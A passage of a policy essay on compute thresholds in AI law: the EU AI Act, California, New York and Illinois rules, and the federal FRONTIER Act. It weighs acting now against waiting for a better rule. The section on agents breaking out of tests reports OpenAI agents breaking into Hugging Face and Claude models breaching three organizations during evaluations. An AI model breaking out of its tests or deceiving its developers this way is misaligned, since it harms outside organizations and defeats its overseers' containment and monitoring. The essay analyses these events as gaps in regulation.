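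By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. In July, the EU amended the Act, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't change Article 51, which sets the threshold. The Commission doesn't seem to have used its power to change the threshold since then either. In October, Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, defended the Act as able to keep up with AI, citing advice from a panel of 60 scientists.

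The EU therefore went more than two years without fixing a threshold that its own officials could change. This supports critics who worry about lock-in. Officials who have the power to update a rule may not use it if they are busy or worry about making the law unpredictable, which Bertuzzi identifies as the main tension.

It is also unclear whether the number should go up or down. Larger training runs are a reason to raise it, as France and Germany wanted, and more efficient methods are a reason to lower it. The Commission left the number alone, which kept dangerous models like H in the earlier example covered but created unnecessary work for the developers of harmless ones like F and G. That mistake is tolerable for a threshold that triggers assessments.

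### Rules that waited for technical standards

Regulators waited for better technical criteria under another part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Companies were supposed to show that they complied by relying on detailed standards from two European standards bodies.

The standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for systems used in areas such as employment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard and were still working on the rest.

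The EU brought its rules for general-purpose models into force without waiting for standards. The Commission hasn't requested any for these models and instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote in consultation with companies and others. The code gives developers less legal certainty than a standard would, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

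This comparison is limited because the high-risk rules apply to far more companies and products, so starting them without standards might have caused much more confusion. Still, legislators who postpone a rule until the technical work is done should expect that work to take longer than planned.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois used California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but differ from California in other ways. New York's original bill also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, the Reason Foundation notes. That provision could have addressed part of the problem with distillation, but the state dropped it in its March 2026 revision. The RAISE Act, as New York's law is called, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart write that it will require the largest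 developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, much as in California.

Illinois will soon go further and require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California's SB 1047 would have required audits too, using the same compute figure. California will also start to designate and oversee independent organizations that verify AI risks. Legislators have found it much easier to agree on new duties than on a new threshold, and the old threshold hasn't stopped them from adding any.

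A bill in Michigan uses spending instead of compute, and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The Reason Foundation worries that companies will struggle if many more states write their own definitions. That is a good argument for a common threshold, possibly a national one, but states that copy an existing threshold also copy its flaws.

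### Federal oversight without a threshold

The federal government acted first. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government their training runs above 10^26 FLOP, their measures to protect the resulting models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The 10^26 figure was a placeholder, and the Commerce Department had not finished replacing it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

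Revoking the order didn't lead to a better threshold. Federal reviews of new models became voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed laws such as the FRONTIER Act, but the government has mostly used powers that don't mention AI thresholds. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing risks to national security. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite reports that the White House pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

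In October 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that under this approach the government can impose heavy penalties on an AI company without following a specific statute, publishing its reasons or meeting any threshold, and that the company cannot appeal. According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said that the government will likely impose export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato thinks officials could use the same powers to punish a company whose model they consider biased or "too woke".

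Cato's complaint suggests that removing the threshold left the government with less routine oversight but a lot of discretion. Under Biden's order, officials would have received test results for every model above 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they were worried about it. Now they depend on what companies volunteer. When something alarms them, they can impose drastic measures such as export controls, and companies can't predict what will trigger them.

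Biden's threshold would not have prevented this by itself. The government already had the export-control powers while his order was in force, and a rule about which companies must report doesn't limit what else the government may do to them. Cato is asking for a different kind of threshold that specifies when a company has failed in its duties and when the government may intervene. A statute could combine that with an ordinary compute threshold, published reasons and a right of appeal.

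The EU comes closer to this. A developer there knows that training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP will normally bring extra duties, can contest the classification, and faces penalties set out in law. The Commission can also designate other models, but it has to apply published criteria. People who oppose heavy regulation therefore have their own reason to want a statutory threshold, even a crude one. Without it, they might face intervention with no criteria.

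The federal approach is faster. The Commerce Department could act on Anthropic's models while the Commission was still negotiating for access to one of them. But the department gave little public explanation, so outsiders can't judge whether the restriction prevented harm or whether lifting it was safe.

### The agents that broke out of their tests

Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 show how much a better threshold would have helped. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal model had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency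 reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the training compute of the models involved, so outsiders can't check whether each one was above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. But a threshold only had to identify the two companies as worth regulating, and most of the available thresholds would have done that. Both companies earn far more than California's $500 million revenue threshold and are among the developers with the most compute. They have also signed the EU's code of practice.

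The agents did the damage while the companies were evaluating them. A law with a threshold based on measured capability could not have required precautions during that evaluation if it applied only after the evaluation showed that a model was dangerous. Thresholds based on compute or company spending don't have this problem, because a regulator can know both before the evaluation starts.

The duties are a better place to look for the gap. The table compares how the main rules treat a developer's internal work.

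| Rule | Duties that could apply to internal tests | Possible gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Large developers must say how they govern internal use and report their assessments of the risk | Some break-ins may not count as critical incidents |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Precautions from before training, and incident reports within 72 hours | The incident must clearly raise the risk of mass casualties or similar harm |
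| EU AI Act | Developers must assess risks, secure their models and report serious incidents | Models used only for research before release are exempt |

Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. According to the National Law Review, they also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injures nobody would not meet the first description and may not meet the second.

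SB 1047 defined a safety incident more broadly. As Mowshowitz quotes it, an incident could be a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. The incident still had to increase the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have argued over whether these break-ins did. But this definition fits the break-ins better than the one California adopted after waiting. On this point, the extra year seems to have produced a weaker law against a danger that became real within months of the law taking effect.

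Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so its rules may not apply to incidents in a controlled test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

Virkkunen disagrees about how much this matters. According to Arab 48, she says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Earlier guidance from the European Commission partly supports her, because it treats different stages of a model's development as the same model. On that reading, a developer that releases a model may also be accountable for how it tested earlier versions. But the exemption would still protect a model that the developer never releases, even if the threshold were lower or more accurate. The internal model in Anthropic's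 disclosure may be one such model.

Faster reporting would have helped only somewhat. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic disclosed some of its incidents about three months after they happened. SB 53's 15-day period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it does little about incidents the developer doesn't notice. Regulators would also have to require developers to isolate their agents during tests and monitor what the agents do.

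The Cato Institute cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. However, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. An investigation like this can lead to penalties after the fact, but it doesn't set rules for how other developers run their tests. California could set such rules by adding containment and monitoring to the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, without changing the 10^26 figure.

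## When would waiting be the better choice?

A legislature with a flawed AI bill can pass it now and revise it later, or wait for a better one. Waiting leaves dangerous models uncovered in the meantime, while acting risks the lock-in that some critics fear. A simple formula can compare the two, using five quantities:

- B is the harm the flawed rule would prevent each month.
- C is what the rule would cost each month, including the burden on harmless models.
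- T is the number of months the legislature would otherwise wait.
- q is the probability that the early rule blocks a better one.
- K is the value lost if it does.

Dangerous models that the rule misses make B smaller, so they don't need a term of their own. Acting now is the better choice if

T(B − C) > qK

The left side is what the flawed rule achieves during the time the legislature would otherwise have waited, and the right side is the expected loss from lock-in.

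The figures in this example are invented. If B is $10 million a month, C is $4 million a month and T is 12 months, the flawed rule gains 12 × ($10 million − $4 million) = $72 million. If a better rule would be worth an extra $5 million a month and the early one would block it for three years, K is 36 × $5 million = $180 million. The break-even value of q is 72/180, or 0.4, so the legislature should act now if it thinks the chance of blocking a better rule is below 40%.

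The same formula gives the longest worthwhile wait. A legislator who puts q at 0.2 should wait only if the better rule is less than six months away (0.2 × 180/6). At 0.6, the limit is 18 months. Europe's experience with late technical standards suggests legislators should be wary of optimistic estimates of T.

Lock-in does harm only if someone comes up with a better rule that could otherwise pass and the early rule stops it from passing. If each has a 50% chance, q, the chance of both, is only 0.25. Critics who think legislators will never amend a bad law should therefore still use a low value of q if they doubt that anyone will find a much better threshold.

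A ban could raise C to 12, because it stops harmless models instead of just examining them. The ban would then lose 2 a month, or 24 over the year, even with no risk of lock-in. That is a reason to reject the ban, but a lighter rule with the same threshold might still be worth passing. Advocates of caps would answer that a ban also prevents far more harm. If B were 30, the ban would gain 216 in a year, which is more than K, so acting now would be better even if lock-in were certain.

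### What the formula leaves out

B is an average, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose the whole benefit of $10 million a month comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of preventing a $100 billion disaster. A legislature that waited a year would have about a 99.9% chance of avoiding such a disaster, and its members might conclude that waiting had done no harm. The formula also treats a disaster as a loss that later gains can make up for, which isn't true of human extinction or a pandemic that kills millions. Anyone who wants extra protection against such harms should use a higher B.

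Some losses of innovation are permanent too. Repealing the rule ends C, but a startup that closed because of the rule probably won't reopen. Companies also can't recover what they spent on compliance, as ICLE pointed out. If they had to spend $30 million at the outset, the gain would fall from $72 million to $42 million and the break-even q from 0.4 to about 0.23.

B would be smaller if the rule created the false sense of security that Newsom worried about. If complacency about models the rule doesn't cover caused an extra $3 million of harm a month, B would fall to $36 million and the break-even q to 0.2. At $6 million a month, the extra harm would cancel the rule's benefit.

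### The value of waiting for information

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described a benefit of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered whether to develop a wild area. Nobody can undo the development, but people who preserve the area can still develop it later. If they expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has extra value because it leaves both choices open. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

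Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gives the example of a firm that can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year, the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average after paying for the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773 today, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

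Two changes to the example show what this result depends on.

| Situation | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm can't resell the factory, and learns the new price either way | $600 | $773 |
| The firm can't resell the factory, and learns the new price only by building | $600 | $545 |
| The firm can resell the factory at cost, and learns the new price either way | $827 | $773 |

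Waiting is better only if the investment is hard to reverse and the firm can get the information without investing. If the firm learns nothing while it waits, it earns the same $600, but one year later. If it can get its money back, it does better to build now and sell if the price falls.

The case for waiting is stronger for a costly permanent licensing system than for a reporting duty, because licensing would be harder to repeal. Regulators and licensed companies would both have reasons to defend it. If a reporting duty produces useless reports, the legislature can repeal it, and companies will have lost only what they spent complying.

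Leaving AI unregulated can also have irreversible effects. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no law can undo the release, even if the model later proves dangerous. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning would then favour delaying the release until someone has tested the model. Their theory supports keeping options open, which in AI policy sometimes means regulating early.

### Would the evidence arrive anyway?

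Some evidence becomes available without a law. METR published its evaluations under voluntary arrangements, and the public learned about the break-ins of July 2026 because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. Academics can also test any model the public can use.

But some of the evidence that legislators most need isn't public. Companies often keep their training compute secret, for example, which makes it hard to estimate how fast a compute threshold will go out of date. Waiting another year won't help much if they keep it secret that year too. Evidence about unreleased models is even harder for outsiders to get. On these questions, the legislature can learn only by regulating, like a firm that learns the price only by building.

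Reports required by law come only from developers above the threshold, so they can't show that it is too high and misses dangerous models below it. If examinations keep finding nothing dangerous, the regulator learns only that the threshold may be too low. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring very short reports above a second, lower threshold, or by paying for tests on a random sample of smaller models.

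The evidence might also arrive too late. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes how early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, got almost no arithmetic problems right until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because tests give no credit for partly correct answers. But partial success often doesn't matter in practice either. For example, a hacker who gets through four of five defences hasn't broken in. A legislature that waits to see danger gradually increase before it acts may not get that warning.

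### Deciding now or deciding later

Legislators can also pass a law now and decide some of its content later. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a particular driver broke it.

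Rules cost more to write than standards because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but they cost less to follow and enforce because drivers, lawyers and judges don't have to work it out in each case. Rules are therefore a better investment when similar cases come up often. If researching a good rule costs $10 million, and a standard costs $200,000 per case in legal and technical work, the rule pays for itself after 50 cases.

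Few companies train frontier models. If regulators saw 20 cases a year, they would need two and a half years to see 50, and a rule based on them might be out of date by then. This favours a standard for how developers must manage risk, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions. A standard works less well for deciding who has to comply, since a developer needs to know that before training starts. A legislature can therefore use a compute or spending rule for who is covered and a standard for what they must do, without waiting until it can write detailed technical requirements.

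Kaplow also argued that people often blame rules for errors that come from the rules being too simple. A rule can include as many distinctions as its drafters like. Legislators who find a threshold of 10^26 FLOP too crude can add a separate threshold for biological models or a spending test, and still have a rule that companies can apply in advance.

### Designing a law that can be wrong

Good drafting can change every quantity in the formula except T. The table starts from a pessimistic case in which q is 0.5, so the flawed rule produces a gain of 72 but an expected loss from lock-in of 90. The numbers are again invented, and each row changes only the feature listed.

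| Design | B | C | q | K | T(B − C) − qK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same duties for every model above the threshold | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 180 | −18 |
| Ban on every model above the threshold | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 180 | −114 |
| Examination first, with further duties only for dangerous models | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 180 | +6 |
| Separate threshold for biological models | 14 | 5 | 0.5 | 180 | +18 |
| Power to update the threshold | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 180 | +36 |
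| Expiry after two years | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 60 | +42 |

An initial filter lowers C because most harmless models only have to pass an examination. *Legal Considerations* describes lowering C further by regulating models only while they are unfamiliar. American chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have already made in the United States, and stricter rules apply to substances not on it. An AI regulator could similarly lift some requirements on a model once it understood the model's abilities and risks. But familiar models can still be dangerous, so the regulator should do this only for models it has good reason to think are safe.

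Adding criteria can raise B or lower C, depending on how the law combines them. A criterion that models can meet instead of the compute threshold, like the performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, raises B. A criterion they must meet in addition to the threshold, like the cost test in the final version, lowers C but may also lower B.

An update power lowers q, but American officials can't use one quickly. An agency usually has to publish its proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving some of the steps.

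Congress also has to state clearly what the agency may change. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that made judges accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. *Legal Considerations* warns that permission to update a compute figure might not let an agency consider other factors after a technical breakthrough. If Congress wants to let officials count inference or replace compute with another measure, the statute should say so.

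An expiry date mainly limits how long an outdated rule can block a better one. In the example, the better rule is ready after one year, so a law that expires after two can block it for only one year instead of three, which cuts K from 180 to 60. The expiry date may also lower q, because a legislature that has to renew the law is more likely to reconsider it. But if legislators are busy or deadlocked, a useful law could expire with nothing to replace it. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting only the heaviest duties expire and keeping the reporting requirements.

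### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that uses several of these features. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that they took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Like California's SB 53, it counts later refinement as well as the original training run. It adds duties according to the company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

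| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
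| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed independent organization assess its safety measures, with a report at least every six months |

The tiers keep C low for small companies. A startup that spends $300 million a year on AI would reach $900 million over three years and stay in the lowest tier. But because a company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up, the tiers can also miss a well-funded company with little revenue. A research lab could spend $4 billion on building AI and still be in the lowest tier if it and its affiliates had only $20 million in revenue.

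The bill combines a rule and a standard in the way that Kaplow's analysis suggests. Developers can tell from the figures which tier they are in. The independent organization then applies a much vaguer test to very large developers, judging whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two assessors could easily disagree about that, but Congress would not have to wait for evaluators to agree on a safe capability score.

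It also postpones the hardest duty until developers can meet it. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire an independent organization after the government licensed the first one able to take a client. This resembles the sunrise clause that Dickinson and Frazier suggested, and it makes sense when so few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. A law passed a year later would need a similar period to get started, so the delay doesn't weaken the case for acting now.

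The harshest power, which is also the shortest-lived, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. The company could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. If the Secretary suspended a harmless model, C would be high, but probably not for long.

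This procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict frontier models because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would partly address the Cato Institute's complaint about informal pressure and export controls, but officials could still claim to be acting for another reason, such as protecting trade secrets from a foreign rival.

The bill would also produce some of the evidence that waiting doesn't. Large developers would normally have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. California's law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the federal definition seems more likely to cover break-ins like those of July 2026. From 2028, Congress would get a yearly summary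 of these incidents.

The bill's list of what developers must publish about each new model doesn't include training compute. Officials would need those figures to judge whether 10^26 operations was still a sensible threshold. They might be able to get them in other ways, but adding them to the list would be simpler.

### A threshold that can only go up

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years. The official would have to set them at the level that best covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms. But the official could only raise them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office likewise describes only a power to raise them.

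As algorithms become more efficient, the compute threshold should fall. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with far less compute by the time the first review was due. Even if the Under Secretary agreed that such models were dangerous, he or she would have to ask Congress to cover them. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold.

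If a rule misses more and more dangerous models, B in the formula falls. If B starts at 10 and loses 0.5 a month, it reaches 4 after a year, the same as C. The total gain over the year is about 36 instead of 72, which halves the break-even q to 0.2. After the first year, the rule does more harm than good unless someone improves it. Raising the threshold would lower C but might make B fall faster.

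The restriction addresses the critics' fear that officials will extend the law to ordinary startups, but Congress could do that without ruling out every reduction in the thresholds. For example, it could let officials lower the compute threshold but not the spending ones. A small company whose model became covered would then only have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. Congress could also require published evidence of a specific danger before any threshold is lowered.

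Even raising the thresholds would be slow. The Under Secretary would have to go through the usual public comment process, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final version. That protects companies from sudden changes, but increases could easily lag a year or more behind the technology.

### When a federal law blocks the states

The bill's biggest lock-in risk comes from a section that would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the section's targets. If one of those states found a better threshold, the state couldn't use it for such duties, and everyone would have to wait for Congress to act.

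Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June version from Trahan and Obernolte that would have limited the damage by blocking state laws for only three years. The July text has no time limit. If the early rule blocked a better one for ten years instead of three, K in the example would rise from 180 to 600, and the break-even q would fall from 0.4 to 0.12.

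Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks even three years is too long. He told a panel in December 2026, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His bill failed in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", and he plans to bring it back. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that his bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the federal bill would bar the core duties in his. In this case, the federal bill would block a state from adding duties, but not from using a better threshold.

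A federal law that misses a dangerous model usually leaves the public no worse off than before, unless it also stops a state from regulating that model. It is unclear how far the July text would do this. Its section on state laws refers to any "AI model", which could include a small biological tool. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state might argue that its rules for smaller models are still allowed. Congress could settle this by stating that states may regulate any model below the federal threshold.

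### Is this bill worth waiting to improve?

The FRONTIER Act hasn't come close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and lists no action since. After Democrats won majorities in both chambers that November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce the new version in the next one.

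Trahan's revision would also let stricter state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary of the revision on 19 November, but not the full text. Keeping stricter state laws would lower q, because a state could presumably cover dangerous models that the federal threshold missed. It would also partly make up for the one-way update power, since states could add dangerous models even though federal officials could only exempt harmless ones.

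This would raise C for companies that operate across the country. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel as Fiefia that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. Congress could reduce that cost by requiring states to use common definitions and report forms while letting them choose a lower threshold.

The changes reported so far don't include a power to lower the federal threshold. Adding one would take a few sentences and no new science. If that delayed the bill by three months, the loss from waiting in the original example would be 3 × 6 = 18, and the delay would be worthwhile if the unamended law had more than a 10% chance of blocking the improvement. The amendment might not delay the bill at all, since the sponsors have to reintroduce it anyway. Waiting for a test that reliably identifies dangerous models is a much weaker reason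 to delay, because nobody knows whether the delay, T, would be one year or ten.
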